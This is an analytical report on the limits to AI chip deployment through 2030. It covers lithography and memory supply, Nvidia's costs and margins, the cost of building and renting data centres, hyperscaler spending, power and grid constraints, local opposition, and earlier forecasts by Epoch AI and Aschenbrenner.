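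Export controls prevent China from buying EUV machines, so it is trying to expand without them. Its fabs make 7 nm chips with ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines by printing each fine layer in several passes. Patel expects China to make its own DUV machines by 2030, possibly about 100 a year, but calls that number a very rough guess. Patel also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not to mass-produce them. ASML took five to seven years to get from working machines to mass production. On that schedule, Chinese EUV would add little to world output before the mid-2030s. China could still eventually overtake other countries in total production if AI progress is slow enough to give it time.

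New technology might reduce the need for EUV. Memory makers hope to stack DRAM cells vertically by the end of the decade or early in the next, which would produce far more memory from each EUV pass. Memory accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes needed per gigawatt in Patel's estimate, so halving the passes it needs would raise the ceiling from 200 GW to about 250 GW. But fabs would need extensive refitting first. Some companies are also developing particle accelerators as light sources for lithography. Patel thinks a simple replacement for EUV that scales quickly is very unlikely.

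### Skilled labour and the longer run

Over a longer period, chipmakers could build more fabs and ASML's suppliers could expand, so the main limit might become skilled workers rather than machines. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), argue that worker shortages make a cumulative computing capacity of more than 1e36 FLOP unlikely by 2034, though they think a large expansion from current production is plausible.

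This limit is much looser than Patel's. An H100 running at its peak 8-bit speed for a year performs about 6.3e22 FLOP, so 1e36 FLOP would take 16 trillion H100s running for a year. To reach that total by the end of 2034, the world would have to increase its stock of computing power about 4.5-fold every year from its level at the end of 2025. The stock grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If factories made 620 million H100-equivalents a year from 2030 to 2034, the most Patel's limit allows, they would produce 3.1 billion. Even if all of those ran for the whole five years, they would perform about 1e33 FLOP, a thousandth of the total that Negele and colleagues consider unlikely.

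This result therefore counts against forecasts in which transformative AI arrives soon but needs enormous amounts of computation. It has little bearing on how many chips companies can deploy by 2030. A shortage of skilled labour could still slow individual projects well before then, as Patel's account of the small workforce that makes ASML's optics suggests.

AI itself might ease a shortage of skilled workers. The LessWrong post *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed probably would not speed up chip production much. Such an AI could help with chip design, scheduling and defect analysis, but without capable robots it could not pour concrete, install machines or polish mirrors. These physical tasks take up much of the time needed to open a fab.

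## Pricing a fleet and judging how much could be spent

The number of chips a budget can buy depends on the full cost of deploying each one, which is many times the cost of making it.

### From production cost to selling price

The table adds up the production cost of an H200. It uses $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer, the median price in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and takes the memory price, packaging price and yields from the factory calculation.

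| Part of an H200 | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die | $18,500 ÷ (65 dies × 60% yield) | $470 |
| Memory | 141 GB × $15 | $2,115 |
| Packaging | $17,000 ÷ (30 packages × 97% yield) | $580 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | 3% of the first two rows | $80 |
| Total | | $3,245 |

The packaging row is slightly too high because $17,000 is the price of the more complex wafers that Blackwell chips need. Smaller components and testing would bring the total to roughly $3,500. An H100 has 61 GB less memory, so it costs about $2,600 to make, $900 less. Its price at release was about $34,000, about thirteen times its manufacturing cost.

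Most of the difference is Nvidia's margin. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost it about a quarter of its revenue. The H100's margin would be 92% if production were its only cost. The company-wide figure is lower partly because Nvidia also sells circuit boards, network equipment and complete systems, and partly because newer chips cost more to make. A B200 costs around $6,400 to make, or 17% of its selling price. Research and other overheads took another 8% of revenue, leaving Nvidia with 67% as operating profit.

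A margin this large would normally attract competitors who charge less, but Nvidia's main competitors depend on the same factories and can't add many chips. Buyers bid for a limited supply, and the price rises until some of them drop out. Google avoids much of the markup by designing its own chips. It pays about $5,200 per H100-equivalent for a TPUv7, while a B300 costs its buyer about $17,000.

Production costs are now rising because of memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for HBM could rise by another 70–140% in 2027. Starting from $15 per GB, that would add $3,000 to $6,000 to the cost of a B300. If Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price would rise by 7–14%. To keep a 75% margin, it would have to charge four times the extra cost, and the price would rise by 28–56%. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)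 reports that Nvidia expects its margin to slip to 71–72% in the following quarter, so the company seems to be absorbing part of the increase for now. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that begins in early 2027.

### From a chip to a working site

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI scaling, has estimated what each chip costs together with its server, network and building, for a campus of 100,000 H100s:

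| Item | Cost per H100 |
|---|---|
| Server, including the chip | $33,800 |
| Network within groups of 1,024 chips | $8,200 |
| Network between the groups | $2,000 |
| Land, buildings, cooling, power and construction | $5,000 |
| Total | $49,000 |

A real site gives almost the same figure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The match is partly luck, because New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's but slower, so each H100-equivalent needs more chips and more equipment around them.

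New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW of power capacity, so it cost $32 billion per gigawatt. Patel uses a higher round figure of $50 billion. The cost of computation also depends on which chips a site contains. If $50 billion pays for 350,000 Rubins and everything around them, the cost is $143,000 per Rubin. That is $16,000 per H100-equivalent at 8 bits and $36,000 at 16 bits.

The B300 falls between the H100 and Rubin. It draws twice the H100's power. If the cost of its networks and buildings rises in proportion, they cost about $30,000. Adding the $43,000 chip gives $73,000, or $29,000 per H100-equivalent, not counting the other parts of the server.

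Industry totals offer another check. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. If chip companies add 35 million H100-equivalents that year, as recent growth suggests, that is about $27,000 each. The nine companies' budgets also cover warehouses, ordinary servers and buildings for later years, which makes this figure too high, but other buyers, such as SpaceXAI and the smaller cloud companies, pay for some of the 35 million, which makes it too low.

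### What one, ten and a hundred million would cost

About $27,000 is a reasonable price for new capacity in late 2026, since the B300 calculation and the industry total both give roughly that figure. The table also shows the older price of $50,000 and a price for 2030. The 2030 price is based on the assumption that performance per dollar keeps improving by 32% a year, which would triple it in four years.

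| Fleet, in 8-bit H100-equivalents | At $50,000 each (New Carlisle) | At $27,000 each (2026) | At $9,000 each (2030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 billion | $27 billion | $9 billion |
| 10 million | $500 billion | $270 billion | $90 billion |
| 100 million | $5 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $900 billion |

The 32% trend describes chips, but it may hold for whole sites too. The cost of buildings and cooling depends mainly on how much power they handle, and computation per watt has improved about as fast as computation per dollar. A more serious objection is that the trend comes from years when memory was cheap. If memory makers and Nvidia keep raising prices until new factories open in 2028, the price in 2030 could be well above $9,000. But Rubin may already cost only $16,000 per H100-equivalent at 8 bits, more than halfway down to $9,000.

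These are the costs of buying a fleet, and they leave out replacing chips as they wear out.

### Renting, and how fast chips lose value

AI developers rent most of their chips, so their budgets depend on hourly prices. Patel calculates that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour if the owner spreads the expense over five years. That totals $61,000, enough to cover Nesov's $49,000 and leave $12,000 for electricity, staff, spare parts and interest. In early 2026, some AI developers agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for two or three years.

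The same interview puts the cost of renting a gigawatt for a year at $10–13 billion. Renting 590,000 H100s costs a similar amount, $10.3 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour or $12.4 billion at $2.40.

A rent of $2.40 an hour is surprisingly high for a chip from 2022. Every two years or so, Nvidia triples or quadruples performance and raises the price by 50–100%. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 would be worth only as much as the same computation on a newer chip. Patel estimates that, in that case, a chip that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

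But buyers can't get enough new chips, so the rent for an old one depends on what they can earn with it. Those earnings have risen because models have improved. Patel's example is GPT-5.4, which is much better than GPT-4 and needs less computation per token, so the same H100 now produces more tokens and each is worth more. Bogaart and colleagues report an estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold.

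Higher rents mainly affect new contracts. A developer that signed a five-year contract in 2024 still pays 2024 prices, which gives it an advantage over a competitor that needs chips at short notice. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has more than 98% of its capacity on contracts of over three years, so it can charge the new prices mainly on capacity it adds.

The investor Michael Burry argues that AI chips are really worth using for three years or less, and that cloud companies overstate their profits by spreading the cost over longer periods. The assumption makes a large difference to the rent an owner needs. If running costs are about $0.28 an hour, the break-even rents are:

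| Useful life of an H100 | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.40 |
| 3 years | $2.14 |
| 2 years | $3.08 |

For the H100, the contracts are fairly strong evidence against Burry. Customers were committing to another two or three years on chips that had already run for about two, which implies a useful life of four or five years. The contracts are weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026, which cost more in total and will be three years old around the time new memory and processor factories reach high output. If supply catches up with demand, rents will again depend on what newer chips can do, and Burry's estimate of three years could be right for the 2026 chips.

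### Who is paying

Four companies do most of the spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks what they told investors to expect for the year:

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
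| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

They spent $210 billion from July to September, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July figure only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Dividing a company's annual budget by the price of a chip would overstate how many chips it buys, because some of the money pays for other things, including projects that finish in later years. Patel said that a large part of the $180 billion Google planned to spend in 2026 was for construction to be finished in 2027 and deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029. From July to September, about 35% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went into data centres and 65% into servers and networks. About a third of Amazon's capital spending that quarter was outside its cloud business.

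Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, and had nearly tripled in a year, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. At the revenue and margin it expects for the following quarter, $390 billion would cover more than two and a half years of costs. Nvidia is evidently planning for much higher sales, much higher component prices, or both.

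### Plans for 2027

Companies have not yet published budgets for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 and Google expects a significant increase. Forecasts differ partly because they cover different numbers of companies. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the big four. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers six companies, and TrendForce's latest forecast of just over $1.5 trillion covers nine. TrendForce expects spending to grow 60% in 2027, after 106% in 2026.

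Part of the increase will pay for higher prices. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft then planned to spend to more expensive components. In August, TrendForce forecast that total spending would grow 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. If these forecasts are taken literally, the nine companies would spend 2.2 times as much on memory and 9% less on everything else, while the supply of server memory and HBM would grow only 27%.

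The 68% is hard to believe, because if Google's 65% for servers and networks is typical, memory would cost more than all the equipment that contains it. But even a much smaller rise in memory's share would mean computing power grows more slowly than spending suggests. If the price per H100-equivalent falls by the usual amount in 2027, $1.5 trillion buys about 73 million. If rising memory prices cancel out that fall, it buys about 56 million.

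### Whether they can afford it

Until recently, the big cloud companies paid for data centres out of their profits, but they now have little spare cash left. The big four's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to rely more on debt, leases and guarantees. Meta, for example, will provide only 20% of the $41 billion for two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, then rent the finished buildings.

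Google has also promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies over several years, more than four times its capital spending for 2026. Commitments like this make a sudden fall in spending less likely, but they would do more financial damage if revenue were lower than expected.

A rough calculation shows how much revenue the industry needs. If all nine companies divide their spending between equipment and buildings as Google does, and equipment lasts six years, as Google assumes, and buildings twenty, the assets bought in 2026 and 2027 would lose about $310 billion of value a year. With Burry's three-year life for equipment, the loss would be about $580 billion a year. Revenue would also have to cover electricity, staff and interest.

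Luo (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* ("Alphabet falls more than 9% after hours"), reports that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion, and that Microsoft Azure's grew 48% to $33.2 billion. At that rate, the two together bring in about $256 billion a year, though much of it comes from ordinary computing. Microsoft's new commercial bookings, however, fell 12% from a year earlier.

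Some of the cloud companies' revenue comes from AI developers that spend more than they earn. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, the two companies pay about $90 billion a year. Investors have covered part of the bill. Early in 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion.

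The developers' revenue has grown fast enough to keep investors interested. In late 2025, Anthropic projected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and an operating loss of $5.2 billion before depreciation, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* found that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since passing an annual rate of $1 billion, slowing to sevenfold after July 2025, while OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold. In March 2026, Patel assumed that Anthropic would add $60 billion of revenue over ten months and calculated that serving those customers would take about $40 billion of computing power, which means two-thirds of the new revenue would go to the companies that supply the chips.

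### Longer lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing power would soon slow because larger investments take longer to pay off. Nobody knows whether a thousandfold increase in computing power would earn back its cost. Investors will therefore increase spending in steps of perhaps tenfold, and look at the returns from each step before paying for the next. The steps get slower as they get larger:

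| Investment by one developer | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

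On average, each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware at the time, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that lead times would delay this until around 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would explain only about two years of that delay, and the rest arises because each step can start only after the previous one is finished.

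Investors have not waited so far. Epoch AI's newer figures show OpenAI's spending on computing power tripling each year and Anthropic's quadrupling, both faster than the 2.2-fold trend that was expected to slow down. Lead times need not add up if companies start each step before finishing the last, as Google did with its turbine deposits. Developers can also judge demand from the revenue of models they already sell. Some projects are also much faster than the typical one to two years, such as the first phase of xAI's Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build. Epoch AI anticipated several of these counterarguments and allowed that the delay per step might be only half as long as it estimated.

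The argument applies better to factories than to budgets. Spending on data centres doubled in 2026, but factories could not increase output as quickly, so part of the money went into higher prices and margins.

### When budgets stop growing

Nesov's argument does not depend on when investors lose patience. The computing power of the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year. Performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, so budgets must be growing about 2.5-fold. Once budgets level off, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and a 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years instead of six. If performance per dollar improved by 32% a year, as in Epoch AI's data, it would take 27 years.

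Nesov accepts the objection that Nvidia would have to cut its prices if spending levelled off, so each dollar would buy more, but estimates that eliminating all the avoidable margin would save at most about 60% of a system's cost. This one-time gain would equal less than three years of progress at the slower rate.

Another reply estimates growth from chip production instead of budgets. If the area of silicon produced each year kept growing 1.3-fold and computation per unit of area 1.2-fold, total computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year. Nesov reaches nearly the same rate by letting budgets grow 10% a year after the slowdown, since 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54. Both rates are far below the recent one. Growth could be even slower, because the 1.4-fold improvement depends on chip designers' research, and they would have less to spend on it if their revenue stopped growing.

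Nesov expects that a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 would bankrupt some AI and cloud companies, and that spending would fall before rising again from a lower level. The scenario also assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy first. If AI systems could do a large share of paid work, their earnings could support much larger budgets.

There are already some signs that spending is levelling off. TrendForce expects spending growth to slow from 106% to 60%. Luo reports that Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, told investors in October that its capital spending will fall in its 2029 financial year and that it will raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing before its 2030 financial year.

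If the nine companies' spending stays at its forecast 2027 level of $1.5 trillion, it will buy about 170 million H100-equivalents in 2030 at $9,000 each. If spending instead grows 25% a year after 2027, it will reach $3 trillion and buy about 330 million. Another three years of 60% growth would take it to more than $6 trillion, between 4% and 5% of the world's economic output. Companies that have already used up their free cash flow could reach that level only if AI revenue grew several-fold or lenders were willing to finance them in the expectation that it would.

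## Checking that the chips can be powered and housed

A chip adds nothing to the fleet until somebody installs it in a building with enough electricity and cooling. Some cloud companies take six months to put new chips into service. Patel also says that technicians have to remove about 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips and either plug them back in or send them back for repair.

### From chips to gigawatts

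For racks of Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' maximum power by 1.53 to include the rest of each server, then by 1.14 to include network switches and other computing equipment. This gives IT power, the power of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI then multiplies by 1.4 to include cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which gives facility power. The three factors multiply to 2.44, so the chips draw about 40% of a site's power.

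The factor for cooling and losses varies from site to site. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. Estimates for the other equipment also vary. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a factor of 1.82 for H100 servers, while the 1,700 W figure uses 1.96. With 1.82, an H100 needs 1,530 to 1,780 W, depending on the factor for cooling and losses.

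The table uses 1,700 W for the H100 and a factor of 2.44 for the newer chips. The H100-equivalents are for dense 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Facility power per chip | Facility power per H100-equivalent | 10 million H100-equivalents | 100 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,700 W | 1,700 W | 17 GW | 170 GW |
| B200 | 2,930 W | 1,160 W | 12 GW | 116 GW |
| B300 | 3,420 W | 1,350 W | 14 GW | 135 GW |
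| Rubin | 4,400–5,600 W | 500–640 W | 5–6 GW | 50–64 GW |

The B300 needs more power than the B200 for the same 8-bit work because Nvidia used the extra power for 4-bit speed and memory. Rubin's large power saving also depends on precision. At 16 bits, a Rubin equals only four H100s, so 100 million H100-equivalents of Rubins would need 110–140 GW, about as much as B200s would.

Rubin's power figures are preliminary, but Epoch AI's projections for Meta's planned Hyperion campus are similar. Epoch projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents and 1,632 MW of IT power, or about 440 W per H100-equivalent. Cooling and losses would raise that to 530–620 W.

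The chips already in use are less efficient because many of them are older. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, or 1,500 W for each of the 20 million H100-equivalents.

Mixing up IT power and facility power causes errors of 20–50%. Patel's gigawatts, for example, are IT power. Grid operators also want about 20% more generating capacity than peak demand. If cooling and losses add 25%, a gigawatt of IT power needs at least 1.5 GW of generating capacity. Average electricity consumption is lower than any of these figures, because sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI.

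### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast and what has happened since

In August 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a single campus could have 1–5 GW by 2030, and that one developer could assemble 2–45 GW by linking sites across the United States. It expected power to limit training runs more than chip production would. On its central estimates, the available power would allow a training run of about 2e29 FLOP, while chip production would allow 9e29.

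The forecast for linked sites started from total US data-centre capacity of about 40 GW. At 15% growth a year, that would reach 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. One developer might put 26% of the 30 GW into a single training run, which gives 8 GW. The range of 2–45 GW reflects uncertainty about growth rates and starting capacity.

The forecast for single campuses looks sound so far. These were the five largest AI data centres in late November 2026:

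| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 845 W |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,268 W |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 809 W |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 878 W |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 827 W |

The ranking changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at about 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of sites this close in size is uncertain. The last column is also weaker evidence than it looks. The B200 works out to exactly 827 W of IT power per H100-equivalent, the same as Fairwater Atlanta, probably because Epoch AI often calculates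 a site's chip count from its power using the same factors.

Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for a single site's computing power has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If power kept doubling every ten months, the largest site would have more than 4 GW of IT power by mid-2028. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest project that Epoch AI tracks, should have about 2.3 GW by then. The trend could still continue, because Epoch AI only counts projects that have started construction, and companies can build a large site in under two years.

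Epoch AI's forecast of 30 GW of US power for AI in 2030 was too low. The 99 sites it tracks have 20.4 GW of facility power and, by its estimate, hold 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power, which implies about 44 GW worldwide. If 72% of that is in the United States, in line with its share of chip sales, the country already has about 32 GW. The uncertainty in the 46% alone puts the US figure anywhere from 19 to 49 GW. Epoch AI deliberately based its forecast on the plans of utilities and analysts, without assuming that developers would pay for large numbers of new power plants.

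Forecasts for the rest of the decade differ widely. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that AI data centres in the United States could need 100 GW by 2030 if the recent trend continues. For comparison, American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres worldwide to triple by 2030. Tripling the 30 GW of late 2025 would give only 90 GW worldwide, which looks low because world capacity seems to have grown by about half in the past year.

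### Why delay matters more than price

In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that a gas power plant would cost up to $4,000 per H100 to build and about $2,000 to run, adding 20% to the price of a $30,000 chip. It expected this to rise to 40% by 2030 because it assumed that chips' performance per dollar would improve faster than their energy efficiency. Its later data show the two improving at about the same rate, so 20% is probably the better estimate.

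Patel reaches a similar conclusion from rental costs. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. Generators that are quick to obtain can cost $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for the most efficient gas plants. At 1,700 W per H100, the difference comes to $3,400 per chip. An H100 rented out at $2.40 an hour brings in that much in two months, so the more expensive generator is worth buying if it gets the chip running two months sooner.

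Connecting to the grid can take much longer than that. The grid operator first has to study how each new plant or data centre would change the flow of power. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that the median wait to connect a power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and later reached 55 months. Developers can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten years and transformers up to two.

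Developers therefore increasingly generate power on site. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, including converted aircraft and ship engines. He expects about half of new data-centre capacity to have its own power supply by the end of the decade. The IEA is more cautious, having found that many on-site gas projects were still at an early stage and that turbines had become harder to get. Many sites will also need batteries, because AI data centres' power draw changes suddenly and gas plants can't easily match it.

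The existing grid could also supply more power, because utilities build it to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid would have 76 GW to spare if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. That cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Patel thinks batteries and rarely used power plants could free up about 200 GW, but acknowledges that the regulation would be difficult.

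Construction workers may be harder to find than generators. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW Abilene site at the peak of construction. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 people. For comparison, the United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a very large constraint but expects companies to ease it by assembling whole rows of servers, with their cooling and wiring, in Asian factories.

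Elon Musk wants to avoid the limits on Earth by putting data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. Patel objects that testing the chips, taking them apart and launching them would take about six extra months, a tenth of a five-year working life. Energy accounts for only 10–15% of a data centre's cost, so cheaper power would save little.

### Power or chips

CNAS concluded in May 2026 that power had been the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production was becoming the tighter limit in 2026. Epoch AI's expected order therefore held at first but had reversed within two years. Epoch AI has also changed its view. A December 2025 article listed on its *AI energy use* page argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

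Executives have publicly disagreed about whether power is limiting chip deployment. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that power was the company's biggest problem and that it could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as TechRadar reported. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he meant a lack of "shells", which are buildings with power and other infrastructure ready for chips. Microsoft was struggling to finish such buildings fast enough near a power supply, which doesn't imply that the country was short of electricity.

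A few months later, in a remark quoted by CNAS, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers, not power. The *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) shows that Wei was passing on what a cloud company had said, which was that it had started arranging its power five or six years earlier and now needed more silicon. A customer that wants TSMC to build more factories has a reason to play down other limits. But Wei also said that TSMC had checked supplies of turbines, racks and cooling equipment and found no problem so far. Wei was more worried about getting enough electricity for TSMC's own factories in Taiwan.

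Both accounts can be accurate because companies sign contracts for chips and for buildings separately, years in advance. Suppose one company has chips that need 3 GW but only 2 GW of finished sites, and another has 3 GW of finished sites but chips for only 2 GW. Together they have 5 GW of each, yet they can run only 4 GW. The first would report a shortage of power and the second a shortage of chips. OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had shifted from power to chips.

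Companies can reduce such mismatches by renting from one another. For example, Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, and Microsoft is due to use a CoreWeave site in Texas. But some mismatches remain, and in October 2026 Microsoft was still waiting for overdue capacity from outside suppliers.

A power shortage can also cause a later chip shortage. CNAS points out that a company expecting to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. If the power then arrives sooner than expected, the factories needed to make chips for the new sites won't have been built yet.

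### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data centres in almost every local ballot measure on the question. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that only Harwood, North Dakota, sided with the industry. Opponents mainly object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

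The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, which found that states with growing demand tended to have lower average prices because more customers shared the cost of the grid. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centres. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) attributes this difference to market rules. Some regions pay generators in advance to be available, based on forecasts of demand, so households can pay more before the data centres exist. Other regions pay only for the electricity delivered.

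On-site generation reduces the strain on the grid but can pollute the air nearby. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 1, reportedly without pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. On-site generation is the quickest way round a slow grid connection, but its pollution can give residents another reason to oppose the next project.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much capacity this opposition will prevent. Patel expects developers to find willing places in Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico, and notes that Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India are also building quickly. But a developer who has to move must find new land, power and workers, and may lose a place in the queue for a grid connection. Even if every rejected project goes ahead elsewhere, some of the chips will start running months or years late.

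## Combining the limits into a forecast for 2030

For each year, an estimator takes the lowest of the limits set by factories, money and electricity and adds that many chips to the stock. The calculation has to cover every year through 2030, because chips that a shortage prevents in 2027 will still be missing in 2030. Some unused supply carries over, since chips that lack a powered building one year can be installed the next.

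Customers' demand would be a fourth limit, but Epoch AI finds it growing much faster than supply.

Each limit is uncertain, so the forecast should use a range for each one. Taking the lowest of the three central estimates would overstate how many chips could be deployed. Suppose each limit has a 50% chance of being above 300 million chips, and the three are independent. The chance that all three are above 300 million is only one in eight, so the lowest is probably well below that. The real limits are partly linked, because a company with more money can also buy more generators. This link makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

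### Epoch AI's 2024 chip projection

In August 2024, Epoch AI projected how many chips a single training run could use by 2030. It started with growth in packaging and HBM, the scarce inputs at the time, and compared it with chip companies' sales forecasts. TSMC forecast 50% annual growth in demand for AI servers, which Epoch AI reduced to about 35% growth in the number of chips after allowing for price rises. It reduced AMD's forecast of 70% to about 60%. Epoch AI settled on growth of 30–100% a year in the number of dies.

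It then checked that there would be enough wafers. Factories were making 100,000–330,000 leading-edge wafers a month, and Epoch AI expected this to grow 5–20% a year. That gives 10–37 million wafers in total by 2030, of which about 20% would go to AI chips. At 39 working H100-sized dies per wafer, that 20% would yield roughly 80–290 million dies, and better designs would make each one more powerful than an H100's.

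Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips could perform 2e30 to 4e31 FLOP a year. At 8-bit precision and 38% utilisation, that is between 80 million and 1.7 billion H100-equivalents, with a geometric mean of about 370 million.

One developer would hold 10–40% of the stock and use about 80% of its share for training. The 80% is based on the assumptions that developers should spend about as much computation on running a model as on training it, and that each year's training uses four times as much as the last. A developer running last year's model while training a new one would then use four chips for training for every one it uses to run the old model.

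The median result is 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP in about four and a half months. The range is 20–400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. If TSMC had devoted all its 5 nm and newer capacity to AI chips from 2024 on, the range would have been 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP.

The same forecast contains another figure of 100 million, which is the number of H100-equivalents the world would need for the trend in training runs to continue. Epoch AI calculated that continuing the trend to 2e29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. The median projection is instead the number that factories could supply to one run.

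### Aschenbrenner and AI 2027

Two other forecasts from the same period also arrive at 100 million. In Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the trend in training computation, about 3.2-fold a year, to the size of the largest training cluster:

| Year | H100-equivalents in the largest cluster | Cost | Power |
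|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

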